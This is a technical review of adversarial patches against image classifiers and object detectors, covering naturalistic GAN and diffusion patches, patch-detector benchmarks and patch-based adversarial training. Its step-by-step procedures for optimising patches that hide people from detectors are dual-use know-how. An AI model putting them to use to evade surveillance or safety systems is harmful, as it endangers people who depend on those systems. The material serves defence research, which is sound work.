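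The attacker can choose every pixel separately in the frames and stickers, but the mask is a grid of 8 × 16 colours. This gives it 384 adjustable numbers, compared with about 30,000 for the stickers. The program enlarges the grid to 80 × 160 pixels, so each colour spans about 10 × 10 pixels, and then bends it to fit the lower half of the face. Before bending, the enlarged grid covers 25.5% of the 224 × 224 image. The program adds the colours to the photograph's pixel values and clips the result to the valid range, so some detail of the face may show through.

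Before retraining, the stickers fooled each network on 94% to 100% of test faces and the masks on 99% to 100%. After retraining, the masks still fooled four of the five networks more than 70% of the time. The VGGFace network kept more than 70% accuracy against stickers and frames but remained very vulnerable to masks. This pattern would be expected if the network had learned a patch-texture shortcut that discounts pixel-sized noise.

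The fifth network, FaceNet, showed the opposite pattern. Retraining cut the masks' success rate from 100% to 24% but helped considerably less against frames and stickers. The test used 100 faces, one per person, so chance is unlikely to explain a drop that large. If retraining always taught networks only to discount fine noise, FaceNet should have stayed vulnerable to the masks.

Size could explain much of the failure on the other networks. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik tested this training against patches whose every pixel the attacker could choose freely, and one of their face networks failed on most images once the patches covered 25% of the picture. A mask of about that size could therefore have defeated a similar network even if it had not been coarse. Size also mattered in tests by Cosgrove and colleagues, whose texture attack fooled the patch-trained VGG16 on 13.1% of images when it covered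 1% of the picture and on 96.1% when it covered half.

The mask also lies over the nose and mouth, whereas Tong and colleagues describe the sticker positions as less important areas of the face. Even on ordinary networks, a single mask shared by 20 faces succeeded in 56% to 91% of cases, and shared stickers succeeded in 0% to 61%. This confirms that a coarse pattern can be a strong attack, but the mask's area and position may have contributed.

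A tester could isolate the effect of the coarse pattern by optimising a second mask of the same shape in which each pixel can vary independently. Every coarse mask is also a possible fine mask, so the best fine mask must do at least as much harm as the best coarse one. If coarse masks succeeded against a retrained network but the search for fine masks failed, the training would have blocked that search without removing the weakness. A plain grey mask would show how much of the damage comes from covering the nose and mouth.

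### Smooth patches of the same size

Metzen and colleagues came much closer to isolating the effect of smoothness, because their noisy and smooth patches covered the same share of the image. The smooth patches were slightly weaker than the noisy ones against the ordinary classifier, but much stronger against the classifier trained on patches that began as noise. That classifier's weakness to smooth patches therefore can't be explained by their being larger or stronger in general.

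However, the filter in this test changed the path of the search as well as the final look of the patch. New patches that started from pictures, without the filter, did nearly as much damage to the same classifier. Their spectra would help to explain why. If most of their energy was also at low frequencies, the classifier would be vulnerable mainly to smooth patches. If they had as much fine detail as the patches that started from noise, a patch could evade this kind of training without being smooth.

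## Naturalistic patches made with generative models

An optimised patch can also avoid the usual noisy look by resembling an ordinary picture, such as a dog or a flower. Attackers wanted such patches mainly because people are less likely to notice a dog on a T-shirt than a garish pattern. They are also a good test of whether a model relies on patch texture as a shortcut, provided they still cause enough errors.

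### Searching a generator's pictures

An image generator is a network that turns a list of numbers, called a latent vector, into a picture. Slightly different numbers give a slightly different picture. An attacker can leave the generator unchanged and search for the numbers whose picture does the most harm.

*Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors* (Hu, Kung and colleagues, 2021) used this idea to hide people from detectors. This is not the team behind the AdvCaT camouflage. Their method, which later comparisons call GNAP, mainly uses BigGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN's generator is trained against a second network that classifies pictures as real or generated. The search works as follows.

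1. The algorithm draws 120 random numbers from a standard normal distribution. They form the latent vector z, which BigGAN turns into a picture of a dog, P = G(z), measuring 128 × 128 pixels.
2. It pastes the dog onto the clothes of the people in a batch of photographs.
3. It runs the detector and finds the most confident person box in each photograph. The loss is the average confidence of these boxes plus a small total-variation penalty:

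   L = (1/N) Σ_i max_j [ D_obj,j(I′_i) · D_person,j(I′_i) ] + 0.1 · TV(P)

Here I′_i is the i-th patched photograph, D_obj,j is the probability that box j contains an object, and D_person,j is the probability that the object is a person.
4. It computes the gradient of L with respect to z, not the pixels, and changes z slightly to lower L.
5. It clips every number in z to the range from −τ to τ, to keep z near the vectors used to train BigGAN.
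6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 for 1,000 passes through the 614 training photographs.

This search adjusts 120 values, compared with 49,152 for a pixel search on a picture of this size, and it can produce only pictures that BigGAN can make. The limit τ was set to 50 in the main experiments, which is very loose, since a number drawn from a standard normal distribution falls beyond ±4 less than once in 10,000 draws. The patches therefore probably owed their natural look mostly to the generator.

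Hu and colleagues scored each detector against its own output on clean photographs, so average precision without a patch was 100%. The optimised dog patch cut the average precision of YOLOv4-tiny, a small detector, to 8.7%. A plain grey patch cut it to 64.7%, so covering the clothes explains only part of the drop.

### Pulling the patch back towards a Pomeranian

Lin, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion to Confusion*, replaced the GAN with Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model. Such a model learns to remove noise from images, and makes new pictures by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step, guided by a text prompt. The method, DM-NAP, starts with a picture made from a prompt such as one asking for a high-quality photo of a Pomeranian. In each round of the search, it mixes noise into the picture's latent representation x₀:

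x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · noise

The factor ᾱ_t falls from about 1 at t = 0 to about 0 at t = 1,000, and the team mostly used t = 500. The diffusion model then removes the noise in three large steps, guided by the same prompt, and the algorithm pastes the result onto the people in the photographs. The loss is the same as in GNAP. Its gradient passes back through the denoising steps to x₀, which the algorithm adjusts before the next round. The denoising in each round pulls the picture back towards a plausible image of a Pomeranian.

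When the noise level t was below about 300, the patches varied too little and resembled those made by adjusting a latent vector directly. Above about 700, the gradient tended to vanish, presumably because so little of x₀ survived the noise. When the team dropped the prompt after the first picture, the patch lost its natural look and was hardly any stronger, lowering YOLOv4-tiny's precision to 8.2%, compared with 8.5% for the dog patch.

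Lin and colleagues also tested an unoptimised patch. The detector YOLOv2 had a precision of 62.7% with that patch and 11.6% with the optimised one, so most of the damage came from the optimisation rather than from wearing a picture.

### Flowers that fool classifiers

Doan, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *TnT Attacks! Universal Naturalistic Adversarial Patches Against Deep Neural Network Systems*, made universal patches for classifiers. They trained a GAN on only 945 pictures of flowers from the web. Their algorithm draws a latent vector of 128 numbers, generates a flower, cuts away its background and pastes it into the lower right corner of a batch of images. It then adjusts the vector to lower

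L = ℓ(x̃, target label) − λ · ℓ(x̃, true label)

where x̃ is the patched image, ℓ the classifier's loss for a given label and λ a weight. The loss is low when the classifier favours the target label over the true one. With 20 steps of 0.01, no number in the vector moves by more than 0.2, so the flower stays close to an ordinary sample from the generator. If it fools enough of the batch, the algorithm checks it on other images. Otherwise it starts again with a new vector.

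One flower that the team found using 100 images made the classifier WideResNet50 label 94% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images as "pineapple". The flowers covered 10% to 20% of the image. Across 256 ordinary flowers that each covered about 20% of the image, the average error rate on 1,000 images was only 30%, compared with 21% without a patch.

Several target classes in the team's examples, such as pineapple and artichoke, look somewhat like flowers, so the patch may work partly because it is an ambiguous picture of the target. Metzen and colleagues noticed a similar resemblance in patches made without a generator. One patch that made a patch-trained network classify an image as an orange looked like an orange. But resemblance can't explain why a flower patch made a face-recognition network identify 97% of people as Barack Obama.

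### What a natural look costs

Restricting the search to natural pictures, like restricting it to coarse patterns, can't make the best patch stronger and usually makes it weaker. Hu and colleagues made five patches whose latent vectors were at different distances from the origin and asked ten people to rank them by how natural they looked. The less natural a patch looked, the better it worked against the detector. They suggest that detectors have learned from large datasets to ignore most natural distortions.

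Larger patches can make up for some of the loss. In another of their tests, GNAP patches cut the precision of YOLOv4-tiny to 17%, but patches half as wide left it at 75%. Doan and colleagues needed flower patches covering about 10% of the image for a reliable attack. When they let the search also change the generator's weights, patches covering 2% were enough, but these no longer looked like flowers.

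Pavlitskaya, Codău and Zöllner (2022), in *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection*, found the same trade-off when they trained a generator and a patch together. One version of the training produced convincing flowers that hid few objects. Another version hid more objects, but its patches no longer looked like flowers. They report that a generator trained beforehand produced realistic patches about as effective as conventional ones.

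Making a patch look natural can weaken it much more when it has to transfer to another model. Claudel, Guo and Xing (2026), in *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations*, attacked systems that search for the same person in pictures from other cameras. On the network they optimised against, unrestricted patches cut mean average precision from 90% to 0.4%, and naturalistic ones cut it to 5%. On a different network, unrestricted patches cut it from 72% to 0.4%, but naturalistic ones only to 43%. A transferred naturalistic patch is therefore an especially weak test of a defence.

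Ratings of how natural these patches look vary between surveys. In surveys by GNAP's developers, GNAP patches were judged natural in 62% to 75% of votes. In the survey by Lin and colleagues, the figure was 14% for a GNAP patch and 69% for a diffusion patch. The surveys used different patches and comparison pictures.

### Eleven defences against 94 patches

Zheng and colleagues tested conventional and naturalistic patches against the same defences. Their benchmark covers 11 defences, 13 attack methods and 11 object detectors. Eight attack methods produced a patch for every detector, and the other five produced patches for only one or two, for a total of 94 patches. The team put each patch on 1,000 photographs, which gave 94,000 images.

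Nine of the defences detect suspicious regions and blank them out or repaint them. The other two, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, offer guarantees under strict assumptions about the patches. Ad-YOLO, the detector with an extra class for patches, is the closest to a patch-trained model. But in this benchmark, Zheng and colleagues used it only to locate patches, then blanked out those areas and passed the image to the detector under attack.

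The average AP50 for people was 92.7% on clean images and 30.7% with patches that hide people from detectors. The best three defences, NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard, brought it back to about 76%. Ad-YOLO reached 63%, and SAC (Segment and Complete), a network trained to outline patches, which it then removes, reached 61%. The two defences with guarantees were tested only on YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN with one kind of conventional patch. With one patch in the scene, they kept 69% to 71%, while NutNet kept 86% to 87%.

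These averages combine kinds of patch that differ greatly in their effect. Without a defence, AP50 was 33.9% under AdvPatch, a standard conventional attack, but 73.5% under GNAP and 71.2% under DM-NAP. The next table shows how many points six of the defences added and how well they located the patch. The overlap score is the number of pixels in both the defence's mask and the true patch, divided by the number in either, counted over all images together.

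| Defence | AP50 change, AdvPatch | AP50 change, GNAP | AP50 change, DM-NAP | Overlap, AdvPatch | Overlap, GNAP | Overlap, DM-NAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | +18.48 | −0.01 | +0.19 | 20.9% | 0.07% | 1.3% |
| Ad-YOLO | +23.45 | +2.00 | +0.93 | 17.9% | 4.6% | 1.8% |
| NAPGuard | +40.47 | +7.78 | +2.78 | 65.2% | 10.6% | 35.0% |
| DIFFender | +17.70 | −5.97 | +0.85 | 8.3% | 13.8% | 7.7% |
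| PAD | +34.47 | +9.67 | +13.36 | 21.4% | 25.5% | 18.6% |
| NutNet | +38.43 | +7.02 | +10.09 | 20.8% | 38.9% | 13.0% |

The naturalistic attacks did less damage, so the defences had less to recover. A rough correction is to compare each defence's gain with the points lost from a clean score of 92.7%. AdvPatch lowered the detectors' score by about 59 points and GNAP by about 19. SAC recovered 31% of the loss to AdvPatch and none of the loss to GNAP, while Ad-YOLO recovered 40% and 10%. Both defences also had overlap scores close to zero on naturalistic patches, so they mostly failed to find the patch.

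Lin and colleagues had already found the same failure with much stronger attacks. Their diffusion patch cut YOLOv2's precision to 11.62%, and adding SAC left it unchanged. SAC raised precision from 2.68% to 24.53% against a conventional patch, and from 12.06% to 16.32% against a GNAP patch. The diffusion and GNAP patches both left precision very low, so a lack of damage to repair can't explain why SAC helped little or not at all against them.

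PAD, by contrast, regained a similar share of the loss to AdvPatch (59%), GNAP (50%) and DM-NAP (62%). It needs no training on patches and looks for regions that don't fit their surroundings. NutNet, which learns to reconstruct clean images and so reconstructs unfamiliar content badly, regained 37% of the loss to GNAP and 47% to DM-NAP. This suggests that the problem comes from learning what patches look like from examples. DIFFender, which uses a diffusion model to find and repaint patches, seems to be an exception. But it lowered the detectors' scores on clean images by about 6 points, which could account for its negative score on GNAP.

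PAD was slow, taking about 32 seconds per image, and in tests with printed patches it often mistook people for patches. It held up fairly well against patches the team designed to evade it, while SAC was easy to evade. But Zheng and colleagues note that PAD's complex segmentation model makes useful gradients hard to obtain, so its weaknesses may simply be harder to find.

### Frequency or distribution

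NAPGuard attributes the success of naturalistic patches to their less conspicuous fine detail. Zheng and colleagues reject this explanation because they found little difference in high-frequency content between conventional and naturalistic patches. They argue instead that naturalistic patches come from a different data distribution, so their overall statistics differ from those of the patches used to develop defences.

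Their frequency evidence is weaker than it seems. They computed the strength of the waves in each set of images and plotted how often each strength occurred, labelling the weak end "High Frequency" and the strong end "Low Frequency". Those labels suit photographs, in which fine waves are usually weak, but a checkerboard has one very strong, very fine wave, which would appear at the end marked as low frequency. A plot of energy against spatial frequency would be a better test. The conventional patches were also fairly smooth, because most of the attacks penalise total variation. Even a perfect measurement might find only a small difference, and it wouldn't show how patch detectors treat rougher patches.

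The evidence for a difference in distribution is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). An image-recognition network turns every picture into a list of features. For each set of pictures, FID uses the mean μ of the features and their covariance matrix Σ, which describes how they vary together:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Tr means the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If one set has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and the other has mean 5 and standard deviation 3, the distance is 9 + 4 = 13.

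For patches made against Faster R-CNN, the distances between the three conventional attacks (AdvPatch, T-SEA and TC-EGA) ranged from 57 to 75. The two naturalistic attacks, GNAP and DM-NAP, were 148 to 173 from each of these. They were also farther from clean images (159 and 156) than AdvPatch was (91), so patches that look natural to people were not necessarily close to clean images by this measure.

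The grouping did not hold for YOLOv2, where GNAP was closer to AdvPatch (97) than the conventional TC-EGA was (142). Zheng and colleagues point out that this TC-EGA patch also evaded defences such as NAPGuard and Ad-YOLO. With NAPGuard, AP50 was 47.5% under TC-EGA and 68.4% under AdvPatch. This exception supports their account, because the TC-EGA patch was unusual and hard to detect even though it did not look natural.

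But FID can't rule out frequency as a cause, because the network's features respond to texture as well as to objects, and a change in fine detail can itself increase the distance. The comparison also leaves out the most relevant distance, between each test patch and the patches each defence was trained on. A more direct test would add fine noise to a GNAP patch, without changing the dog it depicts, and check whether SAC then detects the patch.

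### Retraining on more varied patches

If patch detectors fail because their training patches were too similar, more varied examples should help. Zheng and colleagues retrained three defences on their new dataset, leaving out the conventional attacks AdvCloak and AdvTshirt. The table shows AP50 in per cent before and after retraining.

| Test patches | SAC | Ad-YOLO | NAPGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
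| AdvPatch | 56.5 → 73.3 | 65.5 → 72.1 | 78.5 → 85.1 |
| GNAP | 70.0 → 76.9 | 72.9 → 78.5 | 79.0 → 85.4 |
| DM-NAP | 68.5 → 76.5 | 69.3 → 76.8 | 71.4 → 85.7 |
| AdvCloak (left out) | 4.17 → 71.29 | 18.29 → 22.36 | 52.21 → 73.16 |
| AdvTshirt (left out) | 34.3 → 64.5 | 8.2 → 37.5 | 50.2 → 70.9 |

The gains on GNAP and DM-NAP are weak evidence of how well models handle unfamiliar naturalistic patches, because the training data included patches made with both methods. It probably also included the same patches used in testing. The training share was 56,400 images, which at 1,000 images per patch would be 56.4 patches, so the team must have split the data by image rather than by patch.

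The two attacks left out of training are a better test, but neither is naturalistic. All three defences improved on both, though Ad-YOLO gained only 4 points on AdvCloak. SAC's 67-point gain on AdvCloak is unusually large, and without it the average improvement over the team's 21 comparisons would fall from 15.1 points to 12.5. Most of that gain didn't require the new dataset. SAC reached 63.2% on AdvCloak after Zheng and colleagues retrained it on GAP, an older dataset with 25 kinds of patch.

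Another experiment suggests that training on naturalistic patches helps SAC only a little against new ones. In an appendix, *Diffusion to Confusion* trains SAC further on 10,000 photographs containing diffusion patches drawn from a set of 1,000. This weakened the attack slightly, but it still got past SAC.

Patch detectors can also fail against patterns that don't look natural. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, optimised the pattern on a shirt and trousers pixel by pixel against several defended detectors. The printed clothes hid the wearer from an undefended Faster R-CNN in 96% of images, and from each of nine defended versions, including those using SAC and NAPGuard, in about 65% or more.

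Patch size may matter as much as appearance here. One of the nine, Feature Norm Clipping, caps the magnitude of the detector's internal features at each position to limit local influence. At the usual patch size, it kept average precision above 53% even against patches optimised to defeat it, compared with 37% for the undefended detector. The advantage disappeared with patches 1.5 times as wide, evidently because a cap at each position doesn't stop a patch that covers enough positions.

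### Flowers against patch-trained networks

This evidence about patch-trained models is indirect, because SAC has to find a patch before it can help, whereas a patch-trained detector can find a person without locating the patch. Such a detector might therefore resist a patch that looks like a dog even when SAC fails to detect it. But SAC's failure shows that a network trained on noisy patches can learn to recognise only a narrow range of patches.

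Doan and colleagues tested two patch-trained networks. Wu and colleagues had trained the first, a ResNet-110, with Defense against Occlusion Attacks. Doan's team trained the second, a ResNet-20, using Rao and colleagues' code and optimised patch positions. Both networks classify the small CIFAR-10 images and were trained on patches of 11 × 11 pixels, about 12% of the image. The flower patches were the same size and were designed to make the networks classify images as "car". The table gives accuracy in per cent. LaVAN is another attack that produces noisy patches.

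| Network | No patch | Noisy patches from the defence's own code | LaVAN patches | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense against Occlusion Attacks | 86.5 | 80.4 | 84.6 | 13.8 |
| Rao and colleagues' training | 90.4 | 72.2 | 78.4 | 11.0 |

These results are the most informative so far about what patch training teaches. Both networks still classified most images correctly with the noisy patches, which cover about as much of the image as the flowers, so the flowers usually left enough of the object visible too. An occlusion-invariant network should therefore have coped with the flowers, and so should one that tightly limits how much any small region can affect its output. Memorisation of particular training patches doesn't explain the results well either, if the noisy test patches were new, as the use of the defences' attack code suggests.

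A patch-texture shortcut would explain the pattern. Doan and colleagues similarly suggest that requiring a natural look forces the search to exploit weaknesses that noisy training patches don't expose. But the networks may instead have learned to mislead searches over pixels, and so may the classifier that Metzen and colleagues trained on patches started from noise. A search over pixels could in principle have produced the flower, so it must have missed patches far more harmful than those it found. Here too, adding fine noise to a flower patch that fools the networks would help to separate the explanations.

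The contrast may be somewhat exaggerated, because the search for noisy patches was perhaps too short. When Rao and colleagues attacked their own network with long searches, smaller patches of 8 × 8 pixels reduced its accuracy to about 60%. Doan and colleagues don't say clearly whether they optimised the flowers against the patch-trained networks or transferred them from an ordinary one, but this matters little here because the flowers succeeded. A test of the patch-trained networks on ordinary flowers would be more useful, but Doan and colleagues report none. They did test 256 ordinary flowers on an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, where flowers covering about 20% of the image raised the average error rate from 9% to 22%.

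*Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) trains the detector YOLOv10 on patches, optimises new patches against the trained detector and repeats the cycle. A generative model could replace the pixel search in this cycle, so that each round exposes the detector to adversarial patches that look like natural pictures as well as ones that look like noise. Li and colleagues tested their PBCAT detectors on a naturalistic patch, but it had been optimised against a different model.

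Doan and colleagues expect that adding flowers to the training patches would help against flowers but leave the network open to other natural objects. Experiments by Metzen and colleagues give some reason for optimism. Their best patch-trained networks had learned from patches that began as varied photographs. When the team transferred patches from weaker networks to a network trained with their full method, none caused a misclassification. These patches included the one that looked like an orange and another with the texture of a fire salamander. Searching a generator's pictures for patches that fool that network itself would be a much harder test.

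## Training on a wider range of perturbations

Adding new kinds of patch to training may only teach a model to recognise and ignore more kinds of patch. But if the patches look very different from each other, it may be easier for the model to learn to rely less on any single region, whatever that region contains. Hardly any studies run the full test for telling these outcomes apart, which is to leave one kind of patch out of training, optimise patches of that kind against the trained model, and compare the resulting errors with those caused by a harmless covering of the same size.

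Zheng and colleagues found that retraining patch detectors on a more varied dataset raised their AP50 by about 15 points on average. Incremental Patch Generation optimised its patches before training began, whereas the methods below keep making new perturbations while the model learns.

### Training a generator alongside the classifier

Gittings, Schneider and Collomosse (2020), in *Vax-a-Net*, trained a patch generator together with the classifier it attacks. The generator takes random numbers and a target class, such as "wallaby", and produces a patch of 64 × 64 pixels in under a second, whereas optimising a patch from scratch takes minutes. It first practises for 500 rounds against a frozen classifier, until about 80% of its attacks succeed. Then the two take turns. The generator learns to make the target class more likely, and the classifier learns to lower

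J(patched image, true label) + J(clean image, true label) + 2 · J(image of the target class, target class)

where J is the classifier's loss for the given label. The last term is there because a classifier could otherwise resist every "wallaby" patch by never answering "wallaby".

The team tested the result with two kinds of patch that the generator had not made. The first was Brown and colleagues' sticker, optimised pixel by pixel. The second was drawn by a small network whose structure favours natural-looking patterns, and the search adjusted that network's weights. The table gives percentage accuracy on 50,000 ImageNet images, with patches covering 10% of each image. The transferred patches come from the ordinary version of each network.

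| Network | Patch | Ordinary training | Vax-a-Net, transferred patches | Vax-a-Net, re-optimised patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | Sticker | 4.1 | 64.2 | 41.0 |
| VGG-19 | Natural-looking | 1.6 | 64.3 | 42.2 |
| Inception-v3 | Sticker | 6.8 | 68.4 | 51.3 |
| Inception-v3 | Natural-looking | 8.2 | 68.9 | 53.7 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | Sticker | 9.3 | 75.0 | 60.7 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | Natural-looking | 8.7 | 74.6 | 54.6 |

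The two kinds of patch did similar damage, so the defence doesn't seem to depend on how they differ in appearance. Memorising particular patches can't explain the results either, because the defended networks were far more accurate than ordinary ones on re-optimised patches. However, the generator's patches looked like garish, abstract versions of the target object, so both kinds of test patch may have resembled them.

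None of the three networks became invariant to occlusion. Transferred and re-optimised patches of the same size hide the same amount on average, yet re-optimising the sticker lowered VGG-19's accuracy by another 23 points. That further drop must come from false evidence. The re-optimised sticker produced its target label on only 5.3% of images, compared with 91% for the ordinary network, so most of the remaining errors were other wrong labels.

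Gittings and colleagues also photographed a printed patch, meant to produce the label "potpie", next to various objects. The ordinary VGG-19 labelled 84 of the 126 photographs "potpie" and 9 correctly, while the defended VGG-19 labelled 5 "potpie" and 71 correctly. The patch was apparently made for the ordinary network, so this would be another test of the defended network against a patch made for a different one.

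### The same idea for detectors

The team applied this approach to object detectors in *Defending Object Detection Networks Against Adversarial Patch Attacks*. Here the patches make the detector report an object that isn't there. They cover 5% to 25% of the image. The test also includes squares of random noise of the same size, which show how much damage comes from covering part of the image alone. The table gives mean average precision in per cent for two of the detectors. Mask R-CNN produces both boxes and outlines for the objects it finds, and the scores here are for the boxes.

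| Test | Faster R-CNN, ordinary | Faster R-CNN, patch-trained | Mask R-CNN, ordinary | Mask R-CNN, patch-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 41.8 | 41.4 | 45.7 | 45.5 |
| Random noise | 35.1 | 36.4 | 38.8 | 40.4 |
| Pixel patches made for the ordinary detector | 3.9 | 33.1 | 4.4 | 40.6 |
| Natural-looking patches made for the ordinary detector | 4.8 | 9.7 | 7.7 | 20.4 |
| Pixel patches made for the patch-trained detector | – | 5.6 | – | 14.9 |
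| Natural-looking patches made for the patch-trained detector | – | 5.1 | – | 17.6 |

An occlusion-invariant detector would score about as well with any patch as with noise. Both patch-trained detectors come close to this on transferred pixel patches, so that test alone could suggest they are invariant. However, the natural-looking patches cut the precision of Faster R-CNN to 9.7%, even though they hide just as much and were not optimised against the patch-trained detectors.

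A patch-texture shortcut would explain that drop. But re-optimised pixel patches did even more damage, and they came from the same procedure as the pixel patches that the detector resisted. Either the new search found patches that looked different, or the detector had learned something narrower than the general look of pixel patches. Gittings and colleagues suspect that the generator didn't produce a wide enough variety of attacks.

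These scores don't show whether the detectors still found the real objects. The patches imitate objects from ten classes, and the scores average over the same ten, so a confident false box on the patch lowers precision even if the detector still finds every real object. Measuring recall would separate missed objects from false boxes.

### A stock of patches, tested on traffic lights

Metzen and colleagues trained their best classifier on a changing set of patches initialised from pictures. Their most harmful attack hid 14% of the image and added false evidence, but lowered its accuracy by only 6 points. For universal patches, this classifier comes closer to occlusion invariance than any other patch-trained model discussed so far.

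The team also attacked the classifier with Sparse-RS, which needs no gradients. The classifier kept 57% accuracy, compared with 27% for one trained on a single evolving patch and 5% for an ordinary classifier. Its robustness therefore doesn't seem to come from misleading gradients. But the team didn't optimise a separate patch for each image, which is a stronger attack.

Each patch in the stock had its own target class, to stop the patches from all drifting towards one pattern. Without these targets, accuracy fell from 55% to 50% against patches saved earlier in training, but rose from 53% to 56% against smooth patches.

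In a second experiment, Metzen and colleagues trained the detector YOLOv3 to find traffic lights. The patches covered 0.45% of the image and never overlapped a traffic light in training, so the detector had to learn to resist false evidence but never had to find a covered light. The table gives mean average precision in per cent. Without a patch, it was 41% for every detector.

| Training | New patches started from noise | New smooth patches |
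|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 9 | 16 |
| One evolving patch, started from noise | 40 | 26 |
| Stock of 10, started from noise | 39 | 35 |
| Stock of 10, started from pictures | 38 | 39 |

As with the classifiers, tests that start from noise hide the differences between training methods. Starting the stock of patches from pictures mattered much less for the detectors than for the classifiers, perhaps because the detection task has only four classes. The smooth patches worked by making detectors report traffic lights that weren't there. The detectors still found nearly as many of the real ones.

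Three searches for patches against the last detector in the table all ended in a red and cyan pattern that did little harm. One search started from noise and two from a piece of a photograph, one of them with a smoothing filter. Because different starting points led to the same pattern, the searches are less likely to have missed a much more harmful patch, though it's still possible.

### How PBCAT builds a training image

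PBCAT also widens training, by combining patches with a faint change to the whole image. For an object with a 100 × 100 pixel bounding box, Li and colleagues make and use the training image as follows.

1. Each object has a 50% chance of receiving a patch. The algorithm draws the centre of the patch at random from a normal distribution around the centre of the box. The side is √2/5 of the box's diagonal, which here gives 40 pixels, so the patch spans 16% of the box.
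2. The algorithm divides the patch into 8 × 8 sub-patches of 5 × 5 pixels each.
3. One backward pass through the detector gives the gradient of the loss for every pixel. The algorithm averages the size of the gradient within each sub-patch and keeps the 32 sub-patches with the largest averages. What remains is a broken-up pattern covering 8% of the box, in the places where a small change would affect the loss most.
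4. It adds both perturbations to the image:

   x_adv = x + M ⊙ δ_p + δ_g

The mask M selects the kept sub-patches. The patch perturbation δ_p can change a pixel by up to 64/255, and the whole-image perturbation δ_g by up to 4/255.
5. Another pass gives the gradients for the detector's weights and both perturbations at once. The algorithm updates the weights to lower the loss. It moves each value in δ_p by 8/255, and each in δ_g by 4/255, in the direction that raises the loss.
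6. The algorithm repeats this eight times on the same batch, then carries the perturbations over to the next batch.

Both perturbations are zero when training begins, so the patches don't start as noise. PBCAT uses one pass for both the detector and the attack, which keeps the amount of compute down. Training Faster R-CNN took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 hours for whole-image adversarial training alone.

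The search by Rao and colleagues takes 125 passes for one patch, with 25 steps and four trial moves at each step. Li and colleagues multiply such figures by the number of objects, so an image with ten objects would need 1,250 passes. That estimate may be too high, since one backward pass can give gradients for all the patches in an image. Li and colleagues didn't test PBCAT against any earlier patch-training method, because adapting those methods to detectors would have been difficult and slow.

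### What each part contributes

Li and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on COCO and tested how well it found people. They optimised three attacks against each trained detector. AdvPatch puts a square patch on each person in a photograph. AdvTexture covers the clothes of a simulated person with a repeating pattern, and AdvCaT covers them with camouflage. The table gives AP50 in per cent.

| Training | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
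|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Square patches only | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Whole-image perturbation only | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Square patches and whole-image perturbation | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
| PBCAT with randomly chosen sub-patches | 59.0 | 14.2 | 47.0 |
| PBCAT | 77.6 | 60.2 or 63.3 | 56.4 |

(The paper gives both figures for AdvTexture.) PBCAT cost little on clean photographs, where AP50 was 95.4%, compared with 96.2% for the ordinary detector.

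Training on patches alone gave no protection, even against AdvPatch. The cap is a likely reason, because AdvPatch replaces pixels completely, while in training the detector never had to detect a person without information from the covered part. This result is weak evidence about patch training that overwrites the image, as in most of the classifier studies.

Adding square patches to whole-image training raised the AdvPatch score by 17 points and lowered the clothing scores by 6 and 20. A detector that merely adds looks to a list might behave like this, improving on the attack most like its training patches and on nothing else. (The comparison isn't exact, because the detector with whole-image training alone came from earlier work with a very similar recipe.)

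Adding the gradient-guided sub-patches raised PBCAT's scores well above those of whole-image training on both kinds of clothing, although no strong perturbation in training had covered more than a small part of a person. That gain is hard to explain if the model only learned to recognise particular patches. But PBCAT still scored about 30 points lower against AdvTexture and 36 points lower against AdvCaT than the 92.5% it reached on simulated people without adversarial clothes, so its detection still depends heavily on what people wear.

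The clothing scores also vary unexpectedly with PBCAT's settings. Keeping 70% of the sub-patches instead of 50% cut the AdvTexture score from 60.2% to 19.0%. Treating every pixel as its own sub-patch cut it to 20.4% but slightly raised the AdvCaT score, to 59.4%. If the detector had learned a general ability to ignore covered regions, such changes should affect both scores similarly. Li and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so some of this variation may be due to chance. They also compared settings on the same three attacks used for their main result, which probably makes the chosen version look better than it is.

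Larger training patches didn't help either. In a version with 16 sub-patches, doubling the side of the patch cut the AdvPatch score from 78.3% to 63.4% and the AdvTexture score from 50.8% to 24.6%. The AdvCaT score fell only from 46.2% to 43.6%. The larger patch covers 64% of an object in a square box, and the algorithm perturbs half of that area. Li and colleagues suspect that such a large patch destroys too much information about the object, or that the detector lacks the capacity to learn from it. Since the object stays partly visible, lost information is probably not the whole explanation.

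The gains also depend on the detector. The next table gives AP50 for FCOS, a single-stage detector, and DN-DETR, a transformer-based detector.

| Detector and training | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS, ordinary | 53.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| FCOS, whole-image | 29.9 | 30.1 | 17.7 |
| FCOS, PBCAT | 58.0 | 55.1 | 26.0 |
| DN-DETR, ordinary | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| DN-DETR, whole-image | 23.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
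| DN-DETR, PBCAT | 56.3 | 16.8 | 56.8 |

Training on whole-image perturbations made FCOS much worse against AdvPatch and gave DN-DETR no protection against adversarial clothing. PBCAT did better than whole-image training in every column of the results table, but DN-DETR trained with PBCAT was still very vulnerable to AdvTexture.

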